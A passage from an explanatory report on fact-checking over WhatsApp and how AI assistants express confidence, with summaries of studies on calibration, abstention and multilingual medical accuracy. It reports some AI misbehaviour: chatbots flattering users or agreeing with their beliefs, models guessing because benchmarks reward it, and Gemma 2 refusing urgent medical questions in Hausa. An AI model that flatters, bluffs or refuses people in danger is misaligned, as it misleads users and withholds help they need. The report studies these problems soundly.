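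Those gains depended on paying people to follow the fact-checks. A randomly chosen 83 per cent of the people who received fact-checks also got monthly quizzes about them, and earned more if they answered most of the questions correctly. The rest got quizzes about popular culture and improved little. People who finished the study earned only 155 rand (just under US$10) in total, on average. But an ordinary fact-checking service doesn't pay people to follow it, so it would probably have less effect.

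The one-sentence text messages worked at least as well as the ordinary podcasts, although the researchers had expected the podcasts to work better. Text is also the cheapest format for someone on a capped data bundle. People opened only about 11 per cent of the links in the text messages. Each message included the verdict, so people could learn it without opening Africa Check's page, but they then had to trust Africa Check without checking its reasoning.

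Receiving fact-checks had no clear effect on how often people said they tried to verify what they saw on social media. Recipients turned to Africa Check more often and to newspapers and broadcasters less. Those who got text messages also did less checking online. This may be sensible, since people who regularly receive reliable verdicts have less need to look for them. But it leaves them no better prepared for a claim that Africa Check hasn't covered, such as a neighbour's advice about a child's medicine.

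The price of data could also have limited checking, but the trial didn't vary it. Many participants seem to have had some general data, since 46 per cent said in the final survey that they would use the internet to check a claim themselves. The researchers counted that as good practice and asking people one knows as bad practice. The mother in Colombia would therefore score lower for asking the neighbour who used to work in a pharmacy, though that may be the best check she can afford.

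People who received the text messages also scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on an index of Covid-19 attitudes and precautions, such as wearing masks and being willing to get vaccinated. They said they shared slightly less of what others had posted, as did people who heard the empathetic podcast. Across the formats, people's views of the government became 0.06 standard deviations more favourable, and they were more willing to vote for the parties in power. Bowles and colleagues point out that many of the fact-checks had corrected wild claims about corruption and incompetence. But a more favourable view of the government isn't necessarily more accurate, and a fact-checker that chose its claims unfairly could push opinion the same way.

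Nearly half of the participants dropped out before the final survey. Dropout was similar in every group, so the comparison is still fair, but the results cover only the people who stayed. The survey was done at the end of the six months, so it can't show whether the gains lasted after the messages stopped. In earlier studies of single corrections, most effects shrank considerably within a few weeks.

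### Tip lines for rumours

WhatsApp users submit claims to a tip line by forwarding suspicious messages to a fact-checker. In June 2020, Meedan, a non-profit that makes software for fact-checkers, reported on tip lines in India, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria that had received more than 180,000 submissions in about nine months. The study drew on nearly 5,700 fact-checks, or about one for every 32 submissions.

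That ratio isn't as bad as it looks, because many people send in the same rumour, and Meedan's software recognises repeats and returns the existing fact-check. Other submissions contain nothing to check. But Meedan didn't report how many people got a useful answer or how long they waited. It was also describing its own product and had support from WhatsApp and Facebook.

J-PAL's *Countering Covid-19 Misinformation through WhatsApp in Zimbabwe* reports that, after the trial, the researchers received a grant to help Kubatana build a bot that would let subscribers check sources without going on the internet. It is unconfirmed whether the bot launched.

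### Free WhatsApp and false claims in Brazil

Critics of zero-rating argue that it helped false claims spread in Brazil. Data-Pop Alliance's *The High Cost of “Free” Data*, an essay by Laila Lorenzon, describes someone who receives shocking news in WhatsApp but has no data to open the link outside the app. The person sees only a slanted headline and may pass it on, which can mislead many others.

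| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Operators favoured WhatsApp over the open web | Measured: Hoskins found that most prepaid offers in 2017 favoured certain apps |
| Many people couldn't open the links they received | Likely from the prices, but not counted |
| They believed more false headlines as a result | Inferred |
| They forwarded more false headlines as a result | Inferred |

The essay gives no measurements for the last three steps. It includes the claim that 164 million Brazilians, 87 per cent of the country's internet users, don't consider themselves internet users because of zero-rating. That figure is hard to believe, because it would mean that Brazil had about 189 million internet users in a population of a little over 200 million, including small children, and that nearly nine in ten of those users didn't know they were online.

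Other things can explain the spread of rumours on WhatsApp. Messages come from friends and relatives, they are easy to forward, and encryption prevents the company from labelling them as false. Data-Pop Alliance itself mentions growing evidence of an organised campaign linked to the office of Jair Bolsonaro, then Brazil's president. Bowles and colleagues cite research that connects misinformation with lynchings in India. The regulator there banned app-only pricing in early 2016, so rumours can do terrible harm without zero-rating.

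The argument could still be partly right, since the price of data may stop some people from opening a link and recognising that a story is false. But the South African trial suggests that people open few links anyway, and Yazan and colleagues found that some people don't search even when it takes one click. Free WhatsApp also carried the corrections in Zimbabwe. The overall effect of free WhatsApp on false beliefs is therefore unknown. Researchers could estimate it by comparing what an operator's customers believe and forward before and after the operator changes its free apps, with another operator's customers as a control group.

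### Asking Meta AI about a forwarded message

In 2025 WhatsApp tested a shortcut for fact-checking messages with Meta AI. WABetaInfo, a site that follows test versions of the app, describes an "Ask Meta AI" option in each message's menu in *WhatsApp beta for Android 2.25.23.24*. Choosing it opens a chat with the assistant, with the message quoted. The assistant receives nothing until the user adds a question, such as whether the story is true, and sends it.

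The test had reached iPhones by September, according to Storyboard18's *WhatsApp trials ‘Ask Meta AI’ feature for real-time fact-checking of messages* (2025). WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp beta for iOS 25.26.10.71* reports that some users of the ordinary app also had the option. It is unconfirmed whether WhatsApp released it to everyone, but users can get the same help by forwarding a message to Meta AI.

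A check like this reaches only the person who asks. If she had asked Meta AI in the family group where the rumour appeared, everyone there could have read the reply. Asking in a group may have become harder. The News International's *Is WhatsApp quietly removing Meta AI from groups?* (2026) reported in September that some users could no longer call up the assistant in group chats, though WhatsApp had not confirmed any change.

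### How well assistants judge news and rumours

*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 48 markets in which 10 per cent of adults used a chatbot for news every week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier.

In the largest test of AI assistants on news in 2025, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Thirty-one per cent had serious problems with sources, such as missing or wrong attributions, and 20 per cent had major errors of accuracy.

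The figure for sources matters most to someone who can't open a link. The study is less informative about rumours, since its questions were about news and current affairs and many of the faults it counted weren't false statements. It also didn't include Meta AI, and companies have since replaced the models it tested with much better ones.

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to what a WhatsApp user does. It asked nine models about 5,000 claims, in 47 languages, that professional fact-checkers had already judged. The questions were simple, such as "Is this true?", and usually in the language of the claim. The study counted a model as certain when it gave a plain verdict, and as abstaining when it hedged or gave no verdict.

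The small models gave plain verdicts most often and were the least accurate. The smallest, a version of Meta's Llama 2, gave verdicts on up to 88 per cent of claims, but only about 60 per cent of those verdicts were right. Calling every claim false would have been about as accurate, since 59 per cent of them were false. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right in up to 89 per cent of its verdicts, but it gave verdicts on less than 40 per cent of difficult claims. At those rates, the small model would give about 35 wrong verdicts in 100 claims, while GPT-4o would give about 4 and leave about 60 claims undecided.

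All nine models are now old, but the finding still matters because cheap services often use small models, and users can't tell a model's size from a confident "yes". The researchers also found that models did worst outside English and on claims from poorer regions. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), which tested five models on 61,500 claims in 30 languages, found large differences in accuracy between languages too.

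Ahmad and colleagues gave eight open models the same 1,500 claims in eight languages, so harder claims in one language could not explain differences between languages. They scored each model by how often it rated a random true claim as more likely to be true than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A small Llama model scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic. Mistral 7B, another small model, scored 0.834 in English and 0.646 in Portuguese. The average gap across all eight models was much smaller, at 0.046.

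The weak Arabic result wasn't mainly due to a lack of knowledge, because a simple statistical test trained only on the Llama model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a claim) scored 0.871 in Arabic. The researchers then calculated how to shift and rotate each language's activations to line up with the English ones, and applied this correction as the model ran. This raised the Arabic score to 0.841 and closed 75 per cent of the gap across all the models. Only a company with access to a model's activations can do this, so an outside charity couldn't add it to Meta AI.

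The eight languages included Portuguese and Arabic but not Spanish, Hindi or Swahili. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found that every method they tried was weak at separating true from false claims in languages with less training data. Good calibration is then of little use. If half of all rumours are true, an assistant that gives every rumour a 50 per cent chance of being true is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone decide which to believe.

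In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on claims in five languages and found that web access improved the models' judgements more than anything else. People on messaging bundles should benefit too, since Meta AI can search the web for them. But the models tended to choose different sources from those that human raters agreed on, and users who can't open the pages have difficulty noticing a poor choice.

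### When one assistant is both source and check

Meta AI can give a real second opinion on a rumour that a person started, even if it is sometimes wrong, but its opinion is worth much less when the rumour came from Meta AI itself. Suppose the mother's cousin asks the assistant for a paracetamol dose and sends her a copy of the answer, which looks like the cousin's own advice. If the dose is wrong and she asks Meta AI to check it, the assistant may well repeat the mistake, especially if it also tends to agree with what users already believe. She would then think that two sources agree, when both answers came from Meta AI.

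Relying on one checker also changes how mistakes spread through a group. Suppose 20 relatives each check the same rumour with a different source, and each source is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On average, 16 relatives get the right answer, and the majority is right more than 99 per cent of the time. If they all ask one assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time and gives everyone the same answer, each relative is more likely to be right. But for one rumour in ten, all 20 get the same wrong answer, so nobody in the group has a different answer that would lead them to object.

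Real relatives don't consult 20 independent sources, and many would otherwise check nothing, so the assistant could still leave most families better informed. The risk would be smaller if the assistant passed on a fact-checker's verdict where one exists, with the organisation's name and the date. The trials in Zimbabwe and South Africa suggest that a short message from a known organisation can change what people believe, even without a web page. Whether Meta AI uses such verdicts when it answers in WhatsApp is unconfirmed.

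## How an assistant should express confidence when checking is expensive

Someone who can't afford to open a web page has to judge an answer mostly by how sure the assistant sounds. The assistant should therefore say how likely its answer is to be right, and suggest a way to check it that uses no data. A permanent warning that AI makes mistakes is a poor substitute for this. The assistant should rarely refuse to answer, least of all in an emergency. Many models don't meet these standards outside English.

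### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

The table compares a well-calibrated assistant, whose stated confidence matches its accuracy, with an overconfident one, using 100 answers at each level of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Right answers, well-calibrated assistant | Right answers, overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 45 |
| 85% | 85 | 70 |
| 95% | 95 | 80 |

The second assistant is 15 points too confident at every confidence level. Researchers average these gaps into a single figure, the expected calibration error, which here would be 15 points. A user who knew about the gap could subtract 15 points from the assistant's stated confidence, but a user who can't check answers has almost no way to discover it.

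### Credit for "I don't know"

Language models often guess when they should admit they don't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) put much of the blame on the tests developers use. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but can't lower it. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

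They propose adding a confidence target, *t*, to the instructions for each question. A right answer still scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0, but a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*). India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine work in a similar way, by deducting marks for wrong answers. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

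The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's confidence, *p*, exceeds the target, *t*. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a target of 50 per cent, 3 points at 75 per cent and 9 points at 90 per cent. The paper prints 2 for the 75 per cent target, but its formula gives 3. A model that is 80 per cent sure should answer at the 75 per cent target, where it would gain 0.2 points on average, and abstain at the 90 per cent target, where answering would lose 1 point on average.

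Training one model to follow different confidence targets was difficult until He, He and colleagues (2026) found out why in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. In the usual method, the model writes several answers to a question, and the training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the spread of the scores. If half the answers are right, the right and wrong answers score 1 and −1 at a 50 per cent target, and 1 and −9 at a 90 per cent target. After the division, both pairs become +1 and −1, so the model gets no signal that errors lose more points at the higher target.

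He and colleagues removed the division and gradually shrank the largest penalties to keep training stable. Their small model then abstained more often when the prompt set a higher target. The table gives its average results on eight tests of mathematics, science and factual knowledge as rough numbers per 100 questions.

| Target in the prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | 26 | 19 |
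| 90% | 41 | 10 | 49 |

At the 90 per cent target, only about 81 per cent of the model's answers were right. The model did respond to the target, but a user who took "90 per cent" literally would see nearly twice as many errors as expected.

### How the price of a check changes the threshold

The penalty for a wrong answer would ideally reflect the real harm it causes, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Users differ, for example, in how much they pay to check an answer.

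Suppose acting on a right answer gains a user 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses 4, and doing nothing is worth 0. The points could stand for money, time or health. If the user can't check, acting on an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.6 − (0.4 × 4) = −1 point on average, so the user does better to ignore it.

Now suppose the user can pay 0.2 points to find out for certain whether the answer is right. They gain 1 point six times in ten and avoid the loss the other four times, so the answer is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points. For a user whose check costs 0.7 points, the same answer is worth −0.1 points and isn't worth using.

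The next table extends this to every level of confidence. The boundary between checking and acting straight away comes from the checking rule described earlier.

| Best response | Check costs 0.2 | Check costs 0.7 | No check available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the answer | Below 20% | Below 70% | Below 80% |
| Check it, then act if it's right | 20% to 95% | 70% to 82.5% | – |
| Act on it without checking | Above 95% | Above 82.5% | Above 80% |

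Good calibration matters much more to the user with the expensive check. Suppose the overconfident assistant, which says it is 85 per cent sure but is right only 70 per cent of the time, gives both users an answer. On average, the user with the cheap check looks the answer up and still gains 0.5 points, while the user with the expensive check acts on it without checking and loses 0.5 points.

The table also shows why stating a confidence level is usually better than abstaining. An assistant that answers only when it is at least 80 per cent sure protects people who can't check, but it withholds answers that others could have checked cheaply and used. If it instead says "I'm about 60 per cent sure", each user can decide whether to rely on the answer or check it first.

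That argument assumes people will ignore an answer when they should, but they may not. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI advice declined to commit themselves 36 per cent of the time in one study and 44 per cent in another. People who could ask an AI declined much less often, although they were just as free to do so. An answer given with only 60 per cent confidence may therefore still push someone into acting. It makes sense for the assistant to abstain when its answer would be little better than a guess, a mistake would do serious harm and waiting is safe.

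### When doing nothing is the worse error

Waiting isn't safe for a child with malaria who can no longer drink. Suppose doing nothing scores −3 points instead of 0, and the other values stay the same. The table shows the value of a 60 per cent answer in each case.

| What the user does | If doing nothing is harmless | If doing nothing costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −3 |
| Acts without checking | −1 | −1 |
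| Pays 0.2 to check, acts if it's right | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Pays 0.7 to check, acts if it's right | −0.1 | −1.3 |

The worst result in the table now comes from an assistant that abstains and leaves the parent to do nothing. Compared with doing nothing, a right answer gains 4 points and a wrong one loses only 1, so the threshold for acting without a check falls from 80 to 20 per cent. In general, if doing nothing loses *b* points, a right answer gains 1 and a wrong one loses 4, the threshold is (4 − *b*)/5.

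The model trained by He and colleagues shows the same reversal. If each wrong answer loses 4 points and an unanswered question loses none, the model scores about +1 point per 100 questions at the 90 per cent target and −49 at the 10 per cent target. If each unanswered question loses 3 points, the scores become −146 and −106, so the model does less harm at the 10 per cent target, where it guesses more.

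Researchers who judge medical answers have run into this problem. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked six models matched questions in English and Hausa and scored the replies against Nigeria's national treatment guidelines. One question described the child who couldn't drink. In another, a tuberculosis patient who felt well after two months asked whether to stop treatment, which normally takes six months.

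The two raters often disagreed about whether a reply was harmful, and nearly all of their disagreements were about garbled or evasive replies to emergencies. One rater looked for harmful content, while the other counted a reply as harmful if it didn't give a person in danger the urgent advice they needed. The researchers chose the second definition for emergencies. One of the models, Gemma 2, usually refused to answer in Hausa, and under this rule its refusals counted as harmful whenever the patient was in danger.

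An assistant that is unsure which treatment to recommend can still give the advice it is sure of. It may be only 60 per cent sure which drug a sick child needs, yet almost certain that a child who can't drink must get to a clinic at once. It can then say "I don't know which medicine, but go now", which gives the most important advice without guessing at the drug. If the parents can't reach a clinic that night, the assistant's best guess may still be better than nothing.

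### Accuracy and confidence in other languages

The best models now answer medical questions almost as well in Swahili as in English. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages, and two medical experts reviewed every translation. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice exam questions that four of the models answered correctly in one part of the test.

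| Model | English | Spanish | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91 | 92 | 91 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 96 | 92 | 88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85 | 84 | 65 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80 | 81 | 37 | 9 |

Spanish speakers lose little accuracy with any of these models, but Zulu speakers can lose a few points or nearly all of it, depending on which model the service uses. Qwen scored 9 per cent in Zulu, which is worse than guessing, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Training on medical text didn't close the gap, since the three specialised medical models also did much worse in Thai, Swahili and Zulu.

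The study in Hausa found an even larger difference. Oladimeji and colleagues scored replies on a scale from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for a harmful one. Five small models, which a clinic could run on its own computer, averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. The one leading commercial model fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. The researchers judged between 25 and 38 per cent of the small models' Hausa replies harmful, depending on how they counted the garbled ones. The study used only 128 replies, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the two kinds of model is too large to be explained by a few unusual questions.

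A less accurate assistant could still be safe if its confidence fell as much as its accuracy, but confidence usually falls less. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open models that give a probability for each choice. Software uses such models to decide, for example, whether to answer a question or pass it to a person. For each model, the researchers found the lowest confidence at which 95 per cent of its English answers were right, then used the same cut-off in 13 other languages.

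| Language | Accuracy compared with English | Confidence compared with English | Right answers above the English cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −1.8 points | −0.9 points | 93.4% |
| Hindi | −4.8 points | −2.9 points | 91.3% |
| Swahili | −7.3 points | −3.9 points | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 points | −5.0 points | 90.0% |

A service that set its confidence cut-off using English answers would therefore get 10 in every 100 Tamil answers wrong instead of 5, and users couldn't tell from the answers. These models choose between fixed options rather than writing replies, so the numbers may differ for a chatbot.

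Older chat models have a similar problem. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o answer exam questions in five languages and say how sure it was. When it used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11 per cent of the time in English and 18 per cent in Mandarin. In *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), Qwen 2.5's calibration error was 17 points in languages with plenty of training data and 27 points in those with little.

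A service can correct much of this with a small set of marked questions. Using 200 in a language, Du and colleagues set a new cut-off that brought accuracy back to 94.7 per cent on average. But the new cut-offs made the models answer fewer questions. At 95 per cent accuracy, they could answer 85 per cent of questions in English but only 60 per cent in Tamil. Recalibration therefore gives Tamil speakers more reliable answers but fewer of them, and only a better model can improve both reliability and the number of questions answered.

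The test questions should come from people who speak the language. On the same reading questions, the models scored 15.3 points lower than in English when a person had translated the text into Tamil, but only 6.2 points lower when an AI had. A charity that tests its chatbot on machine-translated questions may therefore overestimate the chatbot's safety.

Telling a model to be careful is a less precise remedy. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems in English, French and Greek, some of which had no solution. Telling the models to watch for unsolvable problems made them all abstain more often, but models built for many languages also rejected more solvable problems in French or Greek.

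### How people respond to doubt

Expressing doubt helps if the doubt is attached to the wrong answers. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59 per cent of an AI partner's wrong answers. When the researchers added an expression of doubt to only those answers, acceptance of them fell to 34 per cent, and acceptance of correct answers did not clearly change.

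No real assistant can identify exactly which of its answers are wrong. When expressions of doubt were added based on the AI's own uncertainty, they appeared on 29 wrong answers and 13 right ones. Acceptance of those wrong answers fell from 57 to 41 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Acceptance of the right ones fell from 87 to 49 per cent.

If one person had judged each of these 42 answers, the doubt would have prevented about five mistakes but also lost about five right answers. That helps when a mistake loses 4 points and a right answer gains 1, but it hurts in the emergency, where following a right answer gains 4 points over doing nothing and following a wrong one loses only 1.

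Leaving out doubt also affects how much people rely on an answer. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more on plain answers than on answers that claimed to be certain. In their experiment, bilingual people saw the start of an AI's answer to a hard geography question, such as "I think it's…", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The same people were more likely to rely on a hesitant answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so a hedge in Japanese may signal less doubt.

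Developers can't assume that "I think" will have the same effect when translated into Swahili or Hindi. A number, such as "answers like this are right about 6 times in 10", has a more definite meaning, but it is unconfirmed whether Swahili and Hindi speakers would understand and use it better. A number is also only as reliable as the assistant's calibration. Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments in which people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the AI's wording matched its actual confidence.

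### Why a standing disclaimer does little

The notice that Meta AI "may be inaccurate" is easy to add, but tests of similar warnings have mostly been disappointing. In the largest, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw no label, while others saw one of three banners that stayed above the chat throughout.

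A banner that only said the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A second banner warned that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third added that this can damage relationships. People who saw either warning trusted the chatbot slightly less, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but they remained about as convinced that they were in the right and were no more willing to make peace. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

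This experiment was about flattery rather than factual claims, and people may find it easier to doubt a claim about medicine than praise of themselves. However, Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which the standard notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice.

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 Americans advice from GPT-4o on logic questions from a law-school entrance test and on estimating the number of objects in a picture. They chose the advice so that about half of it was good. For some people, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On the logic questions, this reminder was the only one of three measures that clearly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad.

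Even so, people who saw the reminder didn't get significantly more questions right. They saw it only four times, while someone who asks an assistant on WhatsApp ten questions a day would see it 300 times a month. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore a warning that is always there.

### Checks that fit in the message

A better approach is to make checking cheaper. Another 40 words would add only about 0.2 kilobytes to an answer, and could include a quotation, a date and a way to check the answer without using data.

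An assistant that has searched the web can quote the line its answer depends on and name the source. The software should copy that line directly from the page, because a model that retypes it may change a number. A quotation is more useful than a longer explanation. According to Blanchard and colleagues, explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

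A source's date shows whether it may be obsolete. Nigeria's guidelines now prohibit chloroquine for the most dangerous form of malaria, but an old page may still recommend it. The date won't help a parent who doesn't know that treatments have changed, so if the assistant knows of newer guidance, it should say so.

The best free check for the mother in Colombia is the label on her bottle of paracetamol. If her child needs 240 milligrams, she should give 10 millilitres of a syrup that contains 120 milligrams per 5 millilitres, but just under 5 millilitres of one that contains 250 milligrams per 5 millilitres. An assistant that gives the dose in milligrams and asks her for the strength on the label can prevent her from giving double the dose. The label may also list doses by age or weight, which she can compare with the assistant's answer.

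A free check that misses some errors can still make an answer worth using. With the original values, an answer with a 75 per cent chance of being right becomes worth using if the check catches more than 25 per cent of errors. If the answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the check has to catch more than 62.5 per cent.

Farmers can check advice on a small trial plot. Suppose an assistant is 60 per cent sure that planting maize closer together will raise a farmer's yield. Changing the whole field would lose her 1 point on average, so changing a tenth of it would lose 0.1 points this season. If that strip does better than the rest, she can change the whole field next season. That chance adds 0.6 points on average, so trying the advice on a strip first is worth 0.5 points overall. However, rain or pests could make one season's result misleading, and a trial doesn't help with a decision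 that can't wait.

A clinic or an agricultural adviser is a better check for questions that a label or a small plot can't settle. The assistant should name one that is open and within reach. A referral is of little use if nobody replies, as the nurse-midwives behind ASHABot showed.

Asking the user for a missing detail also costs almost nothing in a chat. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which 1,298 members of the public used AI models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people using their ordinary sources. An assistant may be well calibrated on complete questions and still be far too confident about the incomplete descriptions of symptoms that users send.

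An assistant should express more doubt about village markets and clinics than about school science because its answers on local questions are less reliable. High stakes alone should not lower the confidence it states. If it is right 90 per cent of the time about both a bus route and a medicine, it should say "90 per cent" for both, and add a firm instruction to read the medicine's label before giving the dose. If it exaggerates its doubt whenever a question is serious, users can no longer tell a weak answer about medicine from a strong one.

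The evidence for these measures is uneven.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Quoting or naming the source | Promising experiments outside messaging apps; effect in WhatsApp unconfirmed |
| Saying where the assistant tends to fail | People caught more errors in three kinds of task |
| Stronger doubt for some subjects | Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared subjects |
| Giving the source's date | Unconfirmed whether anyone has tested it |
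| Suggesting a label, clinic or trial plot | Unconfirmed whether anyone has tested it |
| Asking for missing details | Need for it is clear; effect in WhatsApp unconfirmed |

A charity with a WhatsApp chatbot could test the label check in a few weeks. It could add a request to check the label to a random half of its answers about medicines, then ask parents how many millilitres they gave and what strength the medicine was.

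### The same answer for every data plan

An assistant can't see how much data its user has left. It could guess from the country or phone model, but many people in Lagos have plenty of general data, and some people with expensive phones have run out. Even if the guess were right, it would be unfair to give poorer people vaguer answers. They have the fewest other sources, so they would lose the most from an assistant that hedged or kept quiet.

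The objection is right about vagueness, but the assistant doesn't need to know anyone's data plan. It can give everyone the same answer, confidence and free check. A person with broadband loses a few seconds reading about the label, and may find checking it quicker than opening a web page. Each user knows what a further check would cost and can decide whether it's worth it. Some people in Kenya and Nigeria told Oyemike and colleagues that they already gave up on AI tools when the data cost more than the answer was worth.

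Users could also set the threshold themselves. In a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, one of the paper's authors said that the confidence target "could change depending on the context". A farmer could type "only answer if you're at least 90 per cent sure", and a parent in an emergency could ask for a best guess. Few people would think to do this, so an assistant could offer the choice as a button under an uncertain answer. For now, the assistant might miss the target, as the model trained by He and colleagues did.

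Some unfairness would remain, because assistants state their confidence most reliably in English and other languages with plenty of training data. If an assistant uses the same confidence cut-off for a Tamil speaker as for an English speaker, she gets twice as many errors, and bringing her error rate down to match means refusing more of her questions. A company that can't yet offer her a better model should at least measure its accuracy in Tamil, state the lower confidence and still give the answer when doing nothing would be worse.
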